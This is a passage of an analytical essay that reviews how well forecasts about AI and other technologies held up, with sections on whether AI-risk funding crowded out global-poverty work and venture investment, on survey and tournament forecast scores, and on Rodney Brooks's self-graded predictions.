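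The economist Eli Dourado gave the most detailed survey of these technologies in *Notes on technology in the 2020s*. He wrote that most applications of machine learning so far were "toys", apart from self-driving cars, which had not really arrived. GPT-3 had produced some fun demos, but he was more impressed by AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He was writing two years before ChatGPT, and he described AI's effect on the economy up to then reasonably well but poorly predicted what language models would soon do.

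Dourado was specific enough for readers to check many of his expectations, along with the company plans he passed on:

| Expectation in 2020 | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Some gene-editing treatments based on CRISPR arrive within a few years | Regulators approved the first, for sickle-cell disease, in late 2023 |
| A fusion start-up or Lockheed Martin gets more energy out than it puts in during the 2020s | An American government laboratory got more out than its lasers delivered in 2022; no company had |
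| NuScale's first small nuclear plant, already late, opens in 2030 | NuScale and its customer cancelled it in 2023 |
| Geothermal start-ups talk of hundreds of gigawatts by 2030 | All the world's geothermal plants came to under 20 gigawatts |
| Boom flies a supersonic test aircraft in 2021 | It broke the sound barrier in January 2025 |
| People fly on SpaceX's Starship by 2023 | Starship had made eleven test flights, none with a crew |

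Biology made real progress. In the sickle-cell trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. But the treatment costs about $2 million and requires chemotherapy, so it is far from the general control over the body on Karnofsky's list.

SpaceX's older rocket, the Falcon 9, did better than Starship, the one Dourado was excited about. By his figures, the Falcon 9 had already cut the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit from $65,400 on the Space Shuttle to $2,600. In 2025 it flew about 165 times, more than the Shuttle did in thirty years. Starlink, the satellite internet service it made possible, grew from thousands of test users in 2020 to more than nine million customers. Starship had still not reached its promised cost of $10 per kilogram.

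Dourado was too pessimistic about the price of grid batteries. He thought demand would keep it high, and cited a Tesla grid battery at $542 per kilowatt-hour. By 2025, a complete grid battery cost less than $120 per kilowatt-hour on average, according to BloombergNEF. Solar power also grew, from about 1% of the world's electricity in 2015 to about 7% in 2024.

In these cases, technologies improved faster when companies could build or use them repeatedly. Factories make solar panels and battery cells by the million, so manufacturers get constant practice at making them cheaper. SpaceX flies the same rocket design every few days. A nuclear plant or a supersonic airliner is large, takes years to build and needs a regulator's approval before anyone learns much from using it. Some physical technologies improved about as fast as software, so Thiel's division between bits and atoms is not quite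 right.

Solar power also makes Karnofsky's three features look less special. By 2016 it had made striking recent progress, and there was a well-supported account of how this would continue, since the price of panels had fallen by roughly a fifth each time total production doubled. Storage was a known obstacle, but batteries were getting cheaper too. A skeptic who told a foundation to fund solar power and batteries could point to a record at least as good as deep learning's. But solar power had no prospect of doing a scientist's job. The case for ranking AI above it depended much more on how many kinds of work AI might come to do than on how promising the field looked.

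### Can AI speed up the others?

Karnofsky's last argument was that unexpectedly strong progress in AI could bring unexpectedly fast progress on almost anything else on his list, and perhaps on several things at once. That would make the comparison between AI and the other technologies less important. *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book that made nanotechnology famous, had already argued that automated design would let people create molecular machines too complex for human designers, according to the Foresight Institute's post.

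AlphaFold is the best-known case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence of amino acids, and by 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

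Designing a useful new protein is harder than predicting the shape of an existing one. David Baker of the University of Washington won the other half of the prize for designing proteins by computer. In 2023 his group described RFdiffusion in *Nature*, an AI program that can design proteins to bind to a chosen target, and some of the designs did so in laboratory tests. The program adapted a method used to generate pictures, which gives some support to Karnofsky's idea of a few general methods, though RFdiffusion itself is a specialised tool for proteins. But a protein that binds to its target in the laboratory may still be toxic, break down in the blood or do nothing for the disease.

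Dourado had already given the main reply in 2020, which was that scientific breakthroughs do not raise productivity until they become widely used products, and that in medicine this takes many years of trials. He did not expect the public to feel AlphaFold's effect until the 2030s. He has been about right so far, since no regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by the end of 2025.

His account of the Covid vaccines shows how little time faster design can save. Moderna had designed its vaccine by 13 January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Almost all of those eleven months went on testing, manufacturing and review, so a perfect AI designer would have saved a few days at most.

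The same arithmetic applies to ordinary drugs. Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop: four to find the right molecule and eight for trials and approval. If AI cuts the search from four years to one, patients get the drug after nine years, and even if AI finds the molecule instantly, they still wait eight.

But AI could also help by choosing better drug candidates. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If better design raised that to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many approved drugs, even if each trial took just as long. This is probably the more important effect in medicine, but it will take years to measure because the trials have to finish first.

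Outside medicine, the obstacles vary. Solar panels and batteries got cheaper mainly because companies made more of them, without much help from AI. Geothermal companies need better drills and, as Dourado stressed, quicker permits. He thought a DC–Baltimore tunnel was possible with existing technology, but it was stuck in environmental review, where an official must still approve the application even if an AI system writes it.

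Karnofsky's claim was about AI that could do everything human scientists do, so none of this refutes it. AlphaFold does one part of a scientist's job, and the models of 2026 do several. Stronger AI might also run laboratories through robots or design trials that need fewer patients. But the Moderna case suggests that the speed of medical progress would still depend heavily on how much testing people insist on before they take a new drug. Dourado thought some of the delay in 2020 was necessary to find the right dose, but that some of the rest was unnecessary because the scientists had expected the vaccine to work all along.

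## Did attention to AI take money and talent from better uses?

AI was a distraction only if it drew money, time or public attention away from better uses, in amounts large enough to matter. People who call it a distraction often skip steps in the argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes a common version, that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from the harm AI does now. One argument for this version is that such talk inflates investment in AI. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT both attracted investors and frightened people. Even if the talk did raise investment, a critic would still have to show that this left less for dealing with present harms.

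### A weekend at Google

Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, thought AI was drawing effective altruists away from causes such as global poverty. He liked effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide where charity does the most good, and had written about members who took well-paid jobs in order to donate to global health charities. In the summer of 2015 he went to its conference on Google's campus in Mountain View. He still associated the movement mainly with providing bed nets and helping caged hens, but most of the people he met wanted to discuss AI, and the main panel included Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell. The programme also included a talk by Jeff Kaufman, *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), which made the case for helping the poor. Kaufman had expected to be on a panel and wrote the talk in the two hours before he gave it.

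In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), Matthews wrote that a movement founded to fight poverty was turning into one that funded computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several attendees told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. He noted that the movement was full of people from the tech industry and that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science was the best way to save the world.

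The "rounding error" came from estimates of how many people might live in the future. Matthews, quoted in Boing Boing (2015), wrote that about 108 billion people have lived so far. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will be about 3 quadrillion, and everyone who lived up to 2015 will make up 0.0036% of it. Bostrom, who allowed for travel between stars and minds running on computers, estimated 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each.

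Matthews objected that the probabilities in such arguments were "literally just made up". A $1,000 donation to MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, would save 10³⁵ lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, but practically nobody if it lowered it by 10⁻⁶⁶. He did not believe anyone understood the risk well enough to tell which was true. When he raised doubts at the conference, the common answer was that even a tiny chance of success outweighed poverty, according to an extract in Ball (2021), *My expected value is bigger than yours*. Matthews recognised this as Pascal's mugging.

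### Carey and Alexander reply

Ryan Carey, who thought AI risk important, replied that MIRI had rejected that kind of argument years earlier and did not need it. He borrowed a comparison with volunteers on an American presidential campaign, who have between a one in 100,000 and a one in 10 million chance of swinging the result. People may doubt that volunteering is worthwhile, but nobody dismisses it merely because the chance is low and the stakes are high. He also thought the case did not require future people to count as much as living ones. If each of the next dozen generations counts for a tenth as much as the present one, together they still outweigh it. As for self-interest, he complained that critics would call people outside computer science uninformed and people inside it self-serving.

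He was less convincing about the odds. He argued that someone who is unsure whether AI is possible, or whether it would be dangerous, should guess closer to 50% than to zero. That may be reasonable for each question separately, but a donor needs every answer to be favorable. Four 50% chances multiplied together give about 6%, and that figure doesn't account for how much another $1,000 would add to the work others are already doing.

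In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander objected to the 10⁻⁶⁶ that Matthews had suggested as the chance of a donation making the difference. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries him off, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up. A presidential election also ends in a tie, and the researcher turns out to have won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander multiplied rough odds for all these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times Matthews's figure. He concluded that nobody should use such numbers. He added that an asteroid strike is far more likely than 10⁻⁶⁶ in any year, so the argument from future lives would still apply to asteroids even if AI were harmless.

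Alexander was right about the number, but much of Matthews's worry remains. With 10⁵² lives at stake, a donation with one chance in 10³⁰ of working would still save 10²² lives on average. The assumed size of the future then makes the donation look worthwhile almost regardless of the odds, which was a large part of what bothered Matthews. Alexander gave less than a third of his donations to work on such risks. He said he couldn't justify this and called it an exception that preserved his sanity.

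### The sums in 2015

Very little money was going to work on AI risk in 2015. Karnofsky's charity evaluator, GiveWell, reported that August that the two main institutes concerned with AI risk, MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, each had about $1 million a year. Musk had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group in Boston, to pass on to researchers. More than 300 applicants asked it for a total of nearly $100 million. It paid $6.5 million to 37 researchers in the first round, according to its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

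The table compares a year's spending on AI risk with other spending at about the same time. The AI risk figure comes from Seb Farquhar's count in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, and the American government figure from AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*. The start-up figure is calculated backward from AI Impacts' provisional estimate of $5 billion in 2016 and growth of about 50% a year. The health figure is from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, and the solar figure is from BloombergNEF.

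| Purpose | Approximate spending in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Work on AI risk | $3.3 million |
| US National Science Foundation division that includes AI | $195 million |
| Investment in AI start-ups | $3.3 billion |
| International aid for health | $36 billion |
| Investment in solar power | $160 billion |

Investors put about a thousand times as much into AI start-ups as was spent in total on the risks of AI. The investment figure excludes what Google and Facebook spent on their own laboratories. If all the money for AI risk had come out of health aid, that aid would have fallen by one part in 11,000.

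Matthews was worried about a much smaller sum, the money that effective altruists control. One commenter on Carey's reply agreed with Matthews that the movement was increasingly dismissing global poverty. But money was not yet leaving that cause. By GiveWell's count, donations to the charities it recommended rose from about $28 million in 2014 to about $110 million in 2015, mostly because one foundation, Good Ventures, gave far more. The 2015 total was more than thirty times what the whole world spent on AI risk.

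These sums also allow a defence of the AI donations without counting the far future. Suppose a health charity saves one life for every $4,000. In 2015, $4,000 was roughly one eight-hundredth of all spending on AI risk. If only the 7.4 billion people then alive count, $4,000 of AI work matches the charity when it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 7.4 billion. The whole field would therefore have to lower that chance by about one in nine million over the year. Someone who takes the danger at all seriously could easily believe it did. But nobody could measure the reduction, whereas researchers had tested bed nets in trials.

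### What Matthews took back

Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews called it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong to dismiss AI. By then he worked for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which pays for a good deal of AI safety research, so he was no longer an outsider.

He gave up two rules of thumb. The first was that if AI were so important, mainstream institutions would already be reacting. In 2015 he had looked for joint warnings from computer scientists, like those climate scientists issue, and for signs that insurers and banks were preparing for a shock, and found neither. He now thinks these institutions are worse at prediction than he assumed, or have less reason to try. The second was to distrust anything that sounded like futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but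 a machine that could outsmart people required too many leaps of imagination.

He replaced them with what he admits is a blunt rule, to trust the people who had predicted transformative AI more than a decade earlier. He still doubts much of what they say. He does not expect 30% annual economic growth or AI-run robot factories in the desert any time soon, and he still considers long chains of speculation hazardous. He says his mistake was to rule out that AI might prove hugely important, but he does not say he should have ranked it above other causes, as its advocates did.

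Matthews conceded the argument about timing and size more fully than the one about priority. His best evidence on priority is what became of three people he met at the conference. Chris Olah, one of Karnofsky's advisers, more or less founded the study of what happens inside neural networks. Amanda Askell, then writing a philosophy doctorate, later shaped the personality of Anthropic's model, Claude. Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, founded the safety group Redwood Research. None of them left a job fighting malaria, so on this evidence work on poverty lost little. But Matthews picked them because they succeeded, and others who made the same choice may have achieved nothing.

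Karnofsky is a better example of a real loss. He had helped create GiveWell, which steered more than $100 million to its recommended charities in 2015 alone, and then spent much of his time on AI. Whether that change did more good depends on how much his AI work achieved, which is far harder to measure than the number of bed nets a charity hands out.

### When AI took most of the venture money

By the 2020s AI's share of investment was no longer small. AI firms received 30% of the world's venture capital in 2022 and 61% in 2025, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Most of the money invested in AI came from investors who hoped for a profit and did not need Bostrom's arguments to persuade them.

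AI does not appear to have taken other firms' funding. AI firms raised almost the same amount in 2025 ($259 billion) as in 2021 ($257 billion), while funding for all other firms fell from roughly $550 billion to $168 billion. Much of the 2021 boom was due to the pandemic, when investors rushed into remote work and telemedicine. AI funding also fell by half between 2021 and 2023, but it then recovered while other funding did not, which is why AI's share of the total doubled after 2022.

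AI may still have crowded out investment in other start-ups in a subtler way. AI firms raised $135 billion more in 2025 than in 2023, and without AI some of that money might have gone to other start-ups, though it might equally have stayed in bonds. Some of the apparent shift may also be a change of label, because the OECD identifies AI firms partly by keywords in their descriptions and may count a drug company that uses machine learning as an AI firm. In China, AI's share of venture capital rose less, largely because investors put more into energy, raw materials and vehicles, which suggests that investment in AI and in other sectors can grow together.

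Start-up funding became heavily concentrated in AI in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic alone raised $217 billion in the first half of the year, 43% of all start-up funding (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In the third quarter, AI start-ups raised $102 billion of the $159 billion in total venture funding, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), though the energy, aerospace and robotics sectors each raised at least $10 billion.

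Investment in health companies began to fall before ChatGPT came out, so AI is unlikely to have caused the slump. HSBC Innovation Banking's *2026 Mid-Year Healthcare Venture Report* (2026) dates it from the second half of 2022 and attributes it to weaker exits, meaning that investors found it harder to sell their stakes, and to more caution about putting further money into the same companies. Funding then recovered during the AI boom, when it should have dropped if AI were taking money from biotechnology. *Venture capital at the start of 2026* (2026) reports that HSBC's totals for health ventures rose from $45.4 billion in 2024 to $60 billion in 2025, and that the bank expected $65–70 billion for 2026.

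HSBC Innovation Banking's *2025 HSBC venture healthcare report* attributes the rebound of 2025 largely to companies whose products use AI. Biologists with good ideas that didn't involve AI may well have had a harder time raising money, and the totals would not show that.

Less evidence is available for climate technology. Venture capital provides little of the money for solar farms and power grids, so a shift toward AI among venture investors would mainly affect young companies with unproven technology. BloombergNEF counted about $2.1 trillion of investment in low-carbon energy in 2024, 11% more than the year before. AI's data centres have also given investors a new reason to build power plants.

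Talent did move towards AI within computer science. Stanford's AI Index found that 19% of new computer science PhDs in North America specialised in AI in 2021, up from 10% in 2010. Other branches of computing presumably lost some good students. It is much less clear that vaccine research or battery chemistry did, because those fields recruit from different degrees.

### Fear of extinction and concern about present harms

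Other critics were more concerned with the harm AI was already doing than with malaria or solar power. The philosopher Luciano Floridi called talk of superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting", and Kate Crawford of Microsoft argued that AI already threatened people who faced discrimination. For instance, software that courts used to predict reoffending was twice as likely to flag black people wrongly. Robert Hart described these objections in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* and replied that the critics had offered no evidence of distraction beyond an appeal to intuition. He thought worry about superintelligence had probably brought money in, and cited a new $13 million centre at Cambridge for studying AI's future. But the centre's funder, the Leverhulme Trust, supports research in many subjects, so the money might otherwise have gone to an unrelated field.

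Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of catastrophe makes the public less concerned about AI's present harms. In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, or stressed its benefits, then asked how worried they were. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more in any case.

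This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a frightening story makes people forget their ordinary worries. It is much weaker evidence about resources, because money and parliamentary time spent on one problem can't be spent on another, even if people can worry about both. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, while the critics feared the effect of years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the finding leaves questions about funding, expertise and regulation open.

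The evidence from 2023, when fear of extinction by AI suddenly became respectable, is mixed. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it granted the group $1.33 million over three. President Biden's order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. But at the British government's AI safety summit in November, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said they had chosen dangers that needed international action, and that existing international bodies and national governments could handle the rest.

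## How accurate were the dated forecasts?

Funders and journalists had to decide how much attention AI deserved when almost none of the forecasts about it had come due. By December 2026, many had come due, from both skeptics and advocates.

### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

Researchers who answered the 2016 survey gave distant dates for HLMI, but they also forecast 32 narrower achievements, such as folding laundry or winning the World Series of Poker. For each, they estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities checked the median answers in February 2023. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore 2023) counts only public results. It also allows for the year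 a laboratory might need to achieve a feasible task, so its deadline falls five and a half years after the survey instead of six and a half.

By his estimate, the researchers had expected about 9 of the 32 milestones by then, and 10 happened. He got the 9 by adding up rough probabilities. For example, fourteen milestones at about 15% each add 2.1, and one at 90% adds 0.9.

A total like this can be right because errors in opposite directions cancel, so Levermore also calculated a Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

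The researchers had given only three points for each milestone, and Levermore rounded down to the nearest one. They saw a 10% chance of AI writing good Python code within three years and an even chance within ten, for example, so he counted their forecast for the deadline as 10%. He rounded anything below 10% up to 10%. His list then gives this calculation:

| Forecast | Milestones | Happened | Did not happen | Sum of squared gaps |
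|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 (0.81 each) | 18 (0.01 each) | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 (0.25 each) | 4 (0.25 each) | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 (0.01) | 0 | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives a score of 0.21. Levermore reports that score in one published version of the analysis and 0.19 in the other. The difference hardly matters, because a single ruling can change the score by more. If one of the six milestones with a 10% forecast had been ruled unmet, the score would have dropped by 0.025. Many of the rulings were debatable, and Levermore thought the true number of milestones reached could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

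He then tested whether the researchers had been too hopeful or too cautious. Moving every date 1.5 times further away would have given a score of 0.26 or 0.27 (his summary and main text differ). Moving every date 1.5 times closer would have given 0.29 in the version that starts from 0.21, and 0.26 or 0.27 in the other. Both changes make the forecasts worse, so the researchers had judged the overall pace about right.

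The researchers were worse at judging which tasks would come first. They did have some idea, because when Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. But someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.21, the same as the researchers. Writing and programming advanced faster than they expected, while robotics and game playing advanced more slowly. They gave an even chance that AI would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds within four years, but it still had not done so in 2023.

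Their worst error may have been about mathematics. They gave AI a 10% chance of proving new theorems good enough for the top journals by 2026, and a 50% chance by 2066. By 2026 AI was proving conjectures that had been open for decades. An event with a 10% chance does sometimes happen, but the 2066 date now looks about forty years too late.

### The same questions six years later

Scott Alexander graded the same list and at first found the results astonishing. He judged that the researchers had dated six milestones too early and six too late. They had given an even chance that AI would write a good high-school history essay by 2023. Alexander thought ChatGPT had just proved that forecast exactly right, although Levermore had ruled that the milestone was not yet met.

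In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander then looked at the summer 2022 survey, whose organisers asked a new group of researchers the same questions. By his count, nine of the milestones had happened by early 2023, all earlier than the new group expected. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had happened before the survey. For example, a program called Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but the median answer in 2022 was that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027.

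Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so read the question as asking for more. Alexander tested this explanation with five milestones that AI had not yet reached when the survey was taken, but first reached about three months later with ChatGPT. The researchers had predicted that these would take four, five, five, nine and ten years.

He suspects that many respondents choose an interval that sounds reasonable, such as five to ten years for something that seems moderately hard, whatever the year. In 2016 that answer happened to be right for a lot of tasks, but in 2022 it was badly wrong for the same tasks. If everyone had reasoned this way, all the dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys, and if everyone had a fixed year in mind, none would have moved. The median date moved three years later, halfway between the two.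 The good score of 2016 is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, and anyone who used it in early 2023 to defend the same field's latest dates was relying on a group that had just forecast the same tasks badly.

### Questions on Metaculus

As well as relying on researchers, Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress in 2019 from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions and gives more weight to users with good records. The tournament had 111 questions, with prize money for accuracy, and the answers were due between six months and more than six years later. By June 2023, 69 questions had clear answers, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) checked the forecasts for those questions.

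Taken together, the forecasts got the pace of change about right because their underestimates and overestimates cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would score on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. They overestimated how much computing power would be available and how many papers researchers would publish, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies.

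An advocate could say that people were underrating AI itself, while a skeptic could say that its effects outside the laboratory were lagging behind its test scores. Prieto thought the pattern fitted the skeptic's account but warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. Some of the questions about computing power concerned the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and in some cases lack the chips that AI uses. The number of new papers in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on progress. Most of the questions closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

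The forecasts were not very accurate in either direction. Metaculus scores numerical questions on a logarithmic scale, where higher is better and treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores 0. The average was 0.70 for these questions and 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. About 30% of the forecasts scored below 0. Forecasts were no worse on questions due after two years than on those due within one, which is mildly encouraging, but the dispute was about 2050, which was much further away.

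Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers who had advised Karnofsky in 2016, ran a similar contest from 2021 to 2023. Forecasters expected the best model to score 57% on MMLU, a set of exam questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. It scored 68%, a result they had considered very unlikely. Their forecast for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was even less accurate. Sarma and colleagues report that by the second year machine-learning researchers had adjusted and their forecasts had improved, but superforecasters, people with proven records in earlier forecasting tournaments, still underestimated progress.

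### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons made forecasts in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. They could revise their answers until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been settled.

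Both groups greatly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* QuALITY tests how well an AI system answers questions about long passages of text.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
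|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave these four results an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes the whole set about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That calculation assumes the results were independent, but all four came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four.

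Progress in mathematics soon surprised the Institute's monthly panel too. Murphy and colleagues reported that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, which is about 4% a year if spread evenly from 2026. The forecast came true near the start of that period, in November 2026, when a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems, that he had found with the company's AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026).

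The tournament's forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected too much of two climate technologies:

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

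The experts had been more accurate on AI but were less accurate on both of these questions. They may have expected faster change everywhere, which would have improved their AI forecasts but worsened their climate ones. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

The typical forecaster, though, did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a lot. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend, even after four months of argument among well-informed people. Part of the reason is that many questions concerned rare disasters, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

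The same people also forecast when advanced AI would arrive. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives a median date of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. The target was a single system that could do four things:

- pass for a human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to catch it out
- answer questions well across many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews
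- learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play

This is a much lower bar than HLMI. Models could easily do the second and third by 2026. The ranges were wide. Superforecasters put 90% of the probability between 2035 and 2120, and experts put it between 2029 and 2097. Only nine of the experts who answered were AI specialists, and their median was also 2046.

In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters seemed to expect very little of AI even in the long run. They gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace human labour fully, or would have transformed the world as much as if it could. They gave a 3.8% chance that AI would be transformative by 2070, defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a year, but only a 3% chance that the economy would grow that fast by 2100. These last two answers are inconsistent, because anything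 that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. However, the figures are medians of quick answers that earned no reward for accuracy, and small inconsistencies are understandable when people guess at very low probabilities, so the difference between 3% and 4% means little.

### Rodney Brooks grades himself

Of the skeptics, Rodney Brooks made the most public attempt to hold himself to account. On 1 January 2018, a few months after his essay on the mistakes people make in predicting AI, he published *My Dated Predictions*, a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He argued that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after it is first demonstrated. He promised to grade the list every New Year until 2050, when he will be 95. He predicted that most of the events would happen "no earlier than" a given year, some "by" a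 given year, and a few not in his lifetime, which he took to mean before 2050.

The table gives some of the more informative ones.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts language models, from 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo served five in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
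| Electric cars make up 30% of American car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot that helps old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one |
| A talking assistant with long-term memory of context, on sale | 2025 | Not yet, by Brooks's ruling |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | Seven flights in 2025, then a two-year pause |
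| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere, in part of one major American city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service comes close, with remote human help |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his 2018 predictions had held up "pretty well" but that he had been a little too optimistic. Many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He had overestimated progress on robots for old people and on delivering parcels to the door. He now thinks no human will land on Mars before 2040, though in 2018 he had thought a landing possible from 2032.

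He names SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as the development he missed. It had flown 46 times when he made the list and 582 times eight years later, and he had predicted nothing about it. Asked whether he saw language models coming, he answers "No and yes". He had written that the next big thing would be something people were already working on and had published papers about, and the paper that introduced the transformer had appeared in June 2017. But he had no idea that it would lead to language models.

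In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) gave early rulings in mid-2026 on seven predictions due between 2026 and 2028, which left 19 open. These rulings look safe. For example, to reach 50 cities before 2028, Waymo would have to double its number of cities in 2026 and then increase it fivefold in 2027.

Other rulings are easier to dispute. Anyone in San Francisco can order a driverless Waymo taxi, and Brooks took about two dozen rides in 2025. He admitted that the service looks like what he had said would come no earlier than 2032, and it came eight years before that. But he did not mark the prediction wrong, because remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do and the cars choose exactly where to stop. He created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that resemble what he predicted but are not what companies had promised.

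His evidence about the staff is good. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars requested human confirmation at once that they blocked junctions. But he did not mention remote help in the prediction he wrote in 2018. In the 2026 revision, he relaxed the definition of "driverless" for the 50-city prediction so that services like Waymo's counted. That was generous, since it made the prediction easier to disprove, though it held under either definition. His prediction for 2032 would have failed under the relaxed definition.

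The ruling on language models is also generous, since he had predicted something "beyond deep learning" and language models are deep networks. In the January scorecard he describes them as built on the same kind of artificial neurons, with many more layers. A stricter judge would say the next big thing was more deep learning. He had also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would carry stories saying the era of deep learning was over, which could happen without the era ending.

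He sometimes ruled against himself. He marked his forecast about the talking assistant as too optimistic, on the grounds that language models retain nothing beyond the text they are given. By then companies were selling assistants that stored notes from earlier conversations and looked them up, so another judge might have counted the forecast as correct. In both this case and Waymo's, he was slow to accept that a machine had done what he described.

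A larger difficulty is that a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" turns out right if the thing happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. Brooks also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. Someone who predicted in 2018 that nothing on his list would happen for a decade would have done nearly as well as he did on most of it. Individual forecasters in the persuasion tournament failed to beat this same no-change rule. Many investors would have done well to follow it in 2018, but its success on robots and rockets is little help in predicting when it will fail.

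The list also included no predictions about mathematics, programming or scientific research, the areas where AI moved fastest, so it could not be wrong about them. Brooks was less careful outside the list. In January 2024 he wrote that there might be another AI winter "just around the corner", perhaps one for the whole technology industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). He hedged with "may", but anyone who sold AI shares or left the field because of this warning would have missed the largest boom in AI's history.

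### Missed dates among the optimists

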